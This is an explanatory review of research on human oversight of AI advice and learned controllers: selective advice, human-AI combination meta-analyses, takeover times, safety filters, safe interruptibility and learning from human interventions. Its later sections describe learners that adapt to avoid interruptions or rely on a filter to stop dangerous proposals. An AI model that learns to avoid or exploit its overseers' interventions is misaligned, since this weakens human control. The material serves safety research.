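People react to selective advice, though not all in the same direction. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) analysed 455 people who each made eight personal-finance decisions. Participants chose an option, read advice written by a language model, and could then change their choice. One group got advice every time. The other group knew that the AI advised selectively, and got no advice on two of the first six decisions. On the last two, both groups received advice that differed from their first choice, and the researchers counted how often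 they switched.

| Participants | Advice every time | Selective advice |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% in self-rated expertise | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| Everyone else | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

The difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant, but the drop among the less confident was not. The advice was always sound and the AI withheld it at random, so better advice cannot explain the result. Participants afterwards rated the burden of repeatedly weighing advice against their own judgement, and Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the result to that burden.

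Suppose an adviser skips 25 of 100 decisions and the rates in the table apply to the other 75. Self-rated experts would accept 40 recommendations, compared with 38 if the adviser made one for every decision, while everyone else would accept 51 instead of 73. Skipping decisions would therefore not reduce the number of recommendations experts accept, and would clearly benefit them if the adviser skipped its least useful recommendations, but it would take a lot of help away from everyone else. Switching to the recommended option did not always improve the decision, however, because some participants had already picked one of the two good options.

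### Offering several acceptable actions

An adviser can also let the person choose among several actions. The system in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) goes further and blocks all other actions. It scales an AI's scores for the possible actions from 0 to 1 and permits those within ε of the top score, with a little randomness at the cutoff. If three actions score 1, 0.95 and 0.7 and ε is 0.1, the person picks between the first two. The AI effectively decides alone when ε is 0, and the person does when ε is 1. The best ε in the range from 0 to 1 does at least as well as either extreme, and an algorithm finds it by trying different values and concentrating on the promising ones.

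In a test of the system, 1,600 people each played ten rounds of a game about containing a wildfire on a ten-by-ten grid. The score was the number of squares saved. The AI alone scored much higher than people alone. At the best setting, people using the system scored 29.65% higher than people alone and 2.31% higher than the AI alone. The second figure is small, and it may be slightly too high because the best setting was chosen from many using the same data. The result is still unusual, because people improved on an AI that was much better at the game than they were. They didn't have to work out when to trust the AI, because the system had already removed the options it scored as clearly bad.

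The game waits for the player. In a physical system, a freely chosen action affects the measurements that the controller uses next, and a series of choices could in principle drive the system out of control. Inoue and Gupta (2018), in *"Weak" Control for Human-in-the-loop Systems*, prevent this in four steps:

1. The controller calculates a nominal action v.
2. It offers a range around v, such as everything from 0.8v to 1.2v.
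3. The person picks any action u in that range, for any reason.
4. The controller uses a model to subtract the effect of u from the next measurement, and bases its next offer on what remains.

The remainder in step 4 is the outside disturbance. The person's choices don't affect it, so they never affect later offers. If the system and the controller are each stable, the combination is stable whatever the person chooses.

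Suppose a power grid is short by 100 MW, and each megawatt customers save reduces the shortfall by one megawatt. The controller asks them to save between 80 and 120 MW. Whatever amount they choose in that range, the remaining imbalance is at most 20 MW. Doubling the width of the range to 60–140 MW would double the maximum imbalance to 40 MW, so the operator can decide how much freedom to allow.

The proof requires an exact model and a system that is stable when left alone, so it doesn't cover the machine in the earlier blending example, whose deviation grows by 20% per step if nobody acts. For such a system, a designer could offer only actions that pass a safety monitor. The invariance proof for safety filters then holds whichever action the person chooses, and the list always includes the fallback's action. Inoue and Gupta also assume that people choose quickly relative to how fast the system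 changes, which is reasonable for heating a building but not for steering a car.

### How people use advice on single decisions

For a one-off decision, the best advice doesn't depend on θ, so the practical problem is that people, on average, aren't very good at following the right advice and rejecting the wrong advice.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, by MIT Sloan's count. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) is a much larger follow-up by the same group. Both use Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

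| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 (1,955 results) |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 (171 results) |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 puts the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it. A g of −0.35 (95% interval −0.52 to −0.18) puts the average combination behind about 64% of the better partner's results.

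The two rows are consistent if people follow advice with little regard to whether it is right. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases and a person in 80%. Someone who follows the AI in a random half of cases is right 85% of the time, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI on yes-or-no questions, the person must make more than half of their overrides in the 10% of cases where the AI is wrong.

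That is easier for people who are better at the task than the AI. The 2024 analysis found that combinations outperformed both partners when people alone did better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better partner. It also found losses on decision tasks and gains on creating content. As AI overtakes people at more kinds of decision, more combinations will presumably do worse than the AI alone.

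In the 2026 analysis, about 94% of the variation in the second row came from real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average of −0.35 is a poor forecast for any particular system. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain when it counted only studies from 2022–23. The 2026 result suggests that this was not a sign of the problem fading with newer systems. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 2024 data and suggests giving people explanations and telling them how their decisions turned out. The studies it compared also differed in other ways, so the suggestion is worth testing in an experiment but is not yet grounds to expect a benefit.

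Most of these studies were not done in workplaces where a default has built up over years, and field evidence is more mixed. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, compared cases in the Dane County trial in which the judge saw the risk scores with cases in which the judge did not. Seeing the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what arrestees did afterwards. The judge may have ignored the scores, or the scores may mostly have matched what the judge would have decided anyway, and the average effect alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

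Staff in shops and warehouses often override algorithms. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car-parts retailer, where merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71.24% of the time, reducing profitability by 5.77%. But the overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing, where the tool had little history to learn from, and reduced profits on products in decline. A retailer could therefore give merchants the final decision only on new products.

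At Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm recommended box sizes but did not account for goods that fold or compress, so workers could sometimes use smaller boxes. At other times they switched to larger ones, perhaps to save effort. In a simple form of adherence-aware advice, Sun and colleagues changed the recommendations that workers would probably have overruled, without trying to make workers more obedient. Overruling fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

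The best results for single judgements come when no one person makes the final decision. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that pooled human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than people or AI systems alone, because the two made different kinds of mistake. The no-free-lunch theorem still applies, so a hospital would need to check the result with its own doctors. The result also doesn't carry over to a doctor who reads the AI's answer first, since the doctor's mistakes may then resemble the AI's.

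### When the system keeps moving

Unlike a doctor reading a scan, a driver supervising an automated car can't take another minute to decide, and a late response has the same effect as ignoring the advice. If a driver acts on 90% of warnings but only 60% of those responses come in time, the effective adherence is 54%. In the remaining cases, the default is whatever the car does with nobody steering.

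The time people need to take back control from an automated system varies widely. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over at 70 miles per hour, with no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, in which a car at that speed travels about 60 to 800 metres. Those who had been reading took longer, and their times varied more. People respond faster when the danger is obvious, but a system designed for the average driver will still give many drivers too little time.

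Attention also fails more gradually. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using an AI's findings because weighing them was too demanding. The radiologists could fall back on reading the scans themselves. When a driver stops checking an automated car, no such default is in operation, because the automation is doing the driving.

Results on single judgements therefore provide little evidence about whether a person can supervise a moving system. A driver who judges very well when to override may still act too late. The wildfire game is closer to supervising a moving system, since each choice affects the next, but its players have no time limit. For continuous control, it is safer to ask people for decisions that can wait, such as which route to take or whether to overtake, and to leave anything needed within seconds to a verified fallback.

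## What the learned policy learns from being overruled

When a fallback or a person takes over from a policy that is still learning, the takeover changes the training data. The policy proposed one action but the system executed another, so the learner has to attribute the result to one of them.

### Which action gets the credit

Suppose a car can either follow a lorry, which earns 6, or overtake it, which earns 10. The arbiter stops some attempts to overtake by braking hard, and the car then earns 0. The learner can treat this 0 in three ways:

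- as a result of overtaking, the action it proposed
- as a result of braking, the action the system executed
- as a result of overtaking, with a further penalty of 5 for the intervention.

The table shows the value the learner ends up assigning to overtaking, and what it then chooses.

| Credit goes to | Arbiter stops 30% of attempts | Arbiter stops 50% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed action | 7, overtake | 5, follow |
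| The executed action | 10, overtake | 10, overtake |
| The proposed action, with a penalty | 5.5, follow | 2.5, follow |

Crediting the proposed action gives the average the combined system actually earns, so it leads to the better choice as long as the arbiter stays the same. Crediting the executed action makes the learner ignore the arbiter. The penalty makes the learner give up overtaking even when overtaking earns more, which is sensible only if interventions do some harm of their own, such as wearing the brakes or taking up a supervisor's attention.

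The figure of 10 may not be a good guide to driving without the arbiter either. If the arbiter stops attempts because of oncoming cars that the learner can't detect, 10 is the value of overtaking on a clear road. If the arbiter stops every attempt, a learner that credits the executed action gets no data on overtaking, so its estimate stays at its initial value.

In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Abel, Salvatier and colleagues give the learner a very large penalty when a human blocks a catastrophic action. The penalty is at least as bad as the one for the catastrophe itself, the system stays where it is, and the learner gets no sign that a person stepped in. They tested this in a simple video game with a speed limit, using a program in place of the human. A learner without this protection eventually played almost as well, but its total reward over training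 was about five times worse.

They also analyze a supervisor who knows the value of each action only approximately. If the supervisor's estimates are all within β of the true values, and it blocks every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate, then it never blocks the optimal action, and every action it allows is at most 4β worse than optimal. With β = 0.1, a single action loses at most 0.4, but these losses can add up over later steps to as much as 40 with a discount factor of 0.99.

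The penalty can also go to the arbiter. In Mguni, Islam and colleagues' *DESTA* (2023), a learned safety policy incurs a fixed penalty each time it takes control, while the task learner receives the reward for whatever action the system executes. This discourages needless overrides without making the learner overly cautious. But it also leaves the arbiter with no incentive to prevent a harm that counts for less than the penalty.

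### Which algorithms take interventions into account

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, cover all these cases with the *modified-action Markov decision process*. It adds one ingredient to an ordinary MDP:

P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the system executes action a in state s when the learner's policy is π.

Without interventions, this is simply π(a | s). A safety filter, a human supervisor or a damaged motor changes it.

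Standard algorithms respond to P_A differently because they value the next state differently. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box inside and 1 for carrying one in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person then shuts the robot down and brings it in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, working outside is worth 1 without interruptions and 0.5 with them.

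- **Q-learning** values the next state by the best action there, even if the system would execute a different one. It values the outside at 1, so the robot keeps going out.
- **Sarsa** values the next state by the action that the system really executes. It values the outside at 0.5, so the robot stays in and sorts boxes.
- **Virtual Sarsa**, a variant, uses the action that the policy itself would pick in the next state, and agrees with Q-learning.
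- **Evolution strategies** compare whole policies by total reward, so they take account of every effect of the interruptions. The robot stays in.

Sarsa therefore learns to avoid states where interventions reduce reward, although it ignores the chance of an intervention in the current state. Evolution strategies adapt to interventions in both current and later states. Langlois and Everitt prove the results for Q-learning and the two kinds of Sarsa in problems small enough for a table of values, provided the system keeps executing every action in every state. The result for ordinary Sarsa also requires a stable solution, which some problems lack.

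Their simulations matched the theory and showed a drawback of ignoring interventions. In one, a robot could collect a small reward by drinking whisky, which made many of its later actions random. Robots trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa drank it, because these algorithms ignore random actions just as they ignore a supervisor's. A designer can avoid this by treating the whisky's effect as part of the environment and recording the actions the policy proposed.

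Even so, Langlois and Everitt suggest that an algorithm that ignores interventions may be preferable when the reward is flawed. It earns less reward, but it keeps proposing the unwanted behaviour, so the supervisor can see that something is wrong with the reward.

### Interruptions that leave no bias

Orseau and Armstrong want a learner to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Let I(s) be the probability that the interruption rule applies in state s, and let θ_t be the probability that an interruption then takes effect. The combined policy is

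π_C(a | s) = θ_t I(s)π_D(a | s) + (1 − θ_t I(s))π_L(a | s),

where π_D is the behaviour during an interruption. The learner is *safely interruptible* if π_L still becomes optimal for the uninterrupted task while θ_t rises to 1. They prove that Q-learning has this property and ordinary Sarsa does not. A small change to Sarsa, the same one that defines virtual Sarsa, gives it the property.

The proof requires a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. It also requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state, so some interruptions must have no effect. One schedule that meets the theorem's conditions sets θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, to 1 − 1/√n after n visits to a state. The chance that an interruption has no effect is then 10% after 100 visits and 1% after 10,000.

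A safety filter can't meet these conditions. It has to work every time, and people most want one where errors are irreversible. The theorem excludes those settings because it requires every state to be reachable from every other. A simulator could safely show what the blocked actions do, to the extent that it matches reality.

A policy that learns to ignore interruptions also doesn't learn to prepare for them. If an operator shuts the robot down at 2 a.m. every night, the robot should put its box down first. Orseau and Armstrong leave such scheduled interruptions as an open problem.

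### Training with the filter switched on

The alternative is to let the learner adapt to the arbiter, by treating a safety filter as a permanent part of the environment. Let φ(s, a) be the action that the system executes when the policy proposes a. The learner then faces an ordinary MDP with

transition probability P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and reward r(s, φ(s, a)),

which amounts to crediting the proposed action. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that the best policy in this MDP, run through the same filter, earns as much as the best of all safe policies.

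The filter must be least restrictive, so it leaves every safe action unchanged. It therefore doesn't alter the best safe policy, and the learner can find that policy. No filtered policy can do better, because the system only executes safe actions. The theorem also assumes that training starts in the safe set, that the environment doesn't change, and that the learning algorithm converges.

A simulated wheeled robot committed no violations during training, in five runs on each of two tasks, when a filter checked each action by simulating a safe stop afterwards. Final rewards matched or exceeded those of learners without a filter. On the task that rewarded speed near a wall, the robot also learned faster, probably because the filter prevented many useless crashes. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) also reports faster learning, along with less rapid switching between the policy and the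 filter. *FAITH* (2026) likewise keeps safety out of the task reward.

A game between four-legged robots provides the clearest evidence for training with the filter on. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had simulated robots race to each other's end of a small field. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The researchers first trained a filter against an adversary that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the playing policy with this filter on, giving the policy no information about the filter and no penalty for overrides.

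The table gives average win rates. Where there are two figures, the second is for the same method with the filter added only after training.

| Training method | Both robots attack | One attacks, one defends |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on during training | 76.5% | 77.5% |
| Game ends at a violation | 56.0%, then 51.3% | 68.1%, then 46.0% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 52.8%, then 53.5% | 51.4%, then 41.6% |
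| Adaptive penalty | 37.2%, then 44.6% | 63.0%, then 49.5% |
| Limit on expected violations | 37.6%, then 40.5% | 22.3%, then 30.6% |

Adding the filter after training made play safer in nearly every case, but it lowered the win rate in half of the comparisons. Policies trained without the filter kept proposing actions that it blocked, whereas the policy trained with it had learned tactics that avoided needless overrides.

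That policy still broke a safety rule in about 10% of games in the first version and 12% in the second. The filter is a neural network, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to it. Against a human opponent, a real robot scored in seven of ten attacks and stopped the opponent in seven of ten defences. The next-best method succeeded in five attacks and six defences, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

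### Replacing abrupt overrides with a smooth transition

A filter can also give a learner too little information. If it replaces a slightly excessive steering command and a wildly excessive one with the same fallback action, both commands have the same result, and the learner can't tell that the first was nearly acceptable.

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, instead execute (1 − λ)a_L + λa_F, where a_F is the fallback's action. The fallback's weight λ depends on a safety margin m, scaled from 1 in clearly safe states to 0 at the boundary:

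λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1).

The learner adjusts the sharpness p. Halfway to the boundary, the fallback's weight λ is 38% if p = 1 and 8% if p = 5. Changing the proposed action by one unit changes the executed action by 1 − λ, so the learner still gets some feedback until the boundary. The random variation it uses to explore is also scaled by 1 − λ, so it explores less near the boundary, where exploring is more dangerous.

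The blend itself carries no safety guarantee, so the design keeps an abrupt trigger that gives the fallback full control at the boundary.

The table compares the method with a Simplex filter that uses abrupt overrides. It gives average rewards over five runs, with the number of safety violations in brackets.

| Simulated task | Abrupt overrides | Smooth transition |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 384.5 (0) | 477.7 (0) |
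| Insulin dosing | −124.0 (0) | −131.2 (0) |
| Flying a quadrotor | 17.5 (50) | 740.8 (0) |
| Walking on rough ground | 1,880.5 (0.2) | 2,015.2 (0) |

Only the quadrotor task shows a clear improvement. The walking results varied too much between runs for the difference to mean much, and abrupt overrides did slightly better on the insulin task.

In another test, the task conflicted with the fallback. The fallback steered a cart to the centre of its track, while the task was to hold it 10 or 20 cm away. With abrupt overrides, the intervention rate stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, and the learner's value estimates became unstable. With the smooth transition, the fallback's weight kept falling. These results are consistent with Oh and colleagues' theorem. The theorem assumes a least-restrictive filter and an algorithm that converges, but the Simplex filter intervenes earlier than it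 has to, and deep reinforcement learning often fails to converge.

### Dependence on the filter

A policy that trains with a filter may never learn to be safe without it. In the filtered MDP, a blocked proposal is worth exactly as much as the action that replaces it:

Q(s, a) = Q(s, φ(s, a)).

So if the fallback's action is the best one available, proposing the dangerous action is also optimal. A car that trains with automatic braking could learn to accelerate towards every red light and leave the stopping to the filter, without losing any reward. The theorem still holds, because it applies to the policy and the filter together.

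Any penalty for interventions, however small, breaks this tie in favour of proposing to brake. A large penalty discourages useful actions, as in the overtaking example. Wu and colleagues used no penalty, but needless overrides made their robot lose games, so there is reason to expect the policy to depend less on the filter. But they tested the policy only with the filter on, so the size of the effect is unknown.

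A low intervention rate is weak evidence that the learned policy is safe without the filter. If a filter intervenes on one step in 1,000 and each intervention prevents a crash, a drive of 1,000 steps without the filter has a 63% chance of ending in a crash. Engineers can measure how much the policy depends on the filter directly by switching the filter off in a simulator.

### Learning from human takeovers

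A person who takes over usually gives the learner more information than a filter does. The person's actions show what to do in states that the robot reached through its own errors, and such states are rare in recordings of people doing the task well. The takeover also signals that the robot was doing something wrong, and some methods learn from this signal alone. But the signal comes late. If a person needs a second to react and the robot acts ten times a second, the mistake happened about ten actions before the takeover. The absence of a takeover is harder to interpret, since the person may have approved or may not have been looking.

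Corrections can also be poor. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained real robot arms on eight tasks and let a person take over at any moment. One task was to hang a decorative knot on a hook. People picked up the knot in much the same way each time, but their movements varied a lot in the steps that needed precision.

Their method therefore imitates people more closely where they are consistent. It estimates the average human action in each state and its spread σ(s), and sets a limit:

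(distance between the robot's action and the average human action)² ≤ 6σ(s) + 0.1.

A weight λ(s) rises in states where the robot exceeds the limit and falls where it does not. Training then minimises

[−Q(s, a) + λ(s) · (distance)²] / (1 + λ(s)).

The robot mostly imitates when λ is large and mostly maximises reward when λ is near zero. On a cabinet-opening task, the average λ rose above 1 early in training and later settled around 0.3, so the imitation term's share of the total weight fell from more than half to about a quarter.

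After training, the robot hung the knot in all 15 test trials. A method that only imitated corrections succeeded in 8, and two other reinforcement-learning methods succeeded in none. The imitation method's success rate had dropped to 40% during training as more poor corrections came in. On another task, giving imitation a fixed weight worked well at first, but performance then declined in a similar way.

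Zhao and colleagues also compared a skilled operator with an unskilled one on a task of pushing a T-shaped block. Their method's success rate was about 74% and fairly steady across the two, while pure imitation averaged 63% and varied much more. There was only one training run per operator, so this is thin evidence that the method tolerates unskilled operators.

Inconsistency is also an imperfect sign of a bad correction. People's corrections vary when several actions work equally well. People can also be consistently wrong, and the method then constrains the robot most tightly to the mistaken action.

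People can also correct too often. Zhao and colleagues found that stepping in at every small error slowed learning and made the policy rely on help. Their operators guided the robot fully for three to five attempts, then let it run until time ran out, stepping in early only if it had made the same serious error twice in the same place. Waiting for a repeated error is reasonable for an arm in a confined workspace, but not for a car, where one serious error could cause a collision.

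### When something changes after the proof

Some guarantees hold no matter how the learned policy changes. The safe-set proof makes no assumptions about the policy, so Oh and colleagues' result applies to every version during training. Likewise, a robustness bound that holds for any advice still holds after the model giving the advice is retrained.

The policy must be tested again after each update to keep the guarantee that it is no worse than the default. If each of 20 updates has an independent 5% chance of falling short by more than the permitted amount, the chance that at least one will is 64%. The permitted shortfalls can also add up if each test compares the new policy with the previous one. Ten updates that each lose 0.1 leave the system one unit below the original default.

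The system itself can change how often people follow its advice. In the earlier two-drug example, the advice helps only if adherence is above 0.5. If a few bad recommendations lower adherence from 0.6 to 0.4, the same advice leaves patients worse off than no advice.

A filter and its fallback can also go out of date, as a braking routine does when the tyres wear. Oh et al. point out that one filter can serve any number of learned policies, but only while the system's dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same. Correcting the filter also changes the conditions the learned policy was trained under, so the policy may start proposing actions that the new filter blocks.

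A policy learned from old logs doesn't automatically improve when people improve the default. If a farm corrects a mistake in its written rule, a policy trained with SPIBB will keep making that mistake in the rarely visited states where it copied the old rule, until somebody retrains it with the corrected rule.
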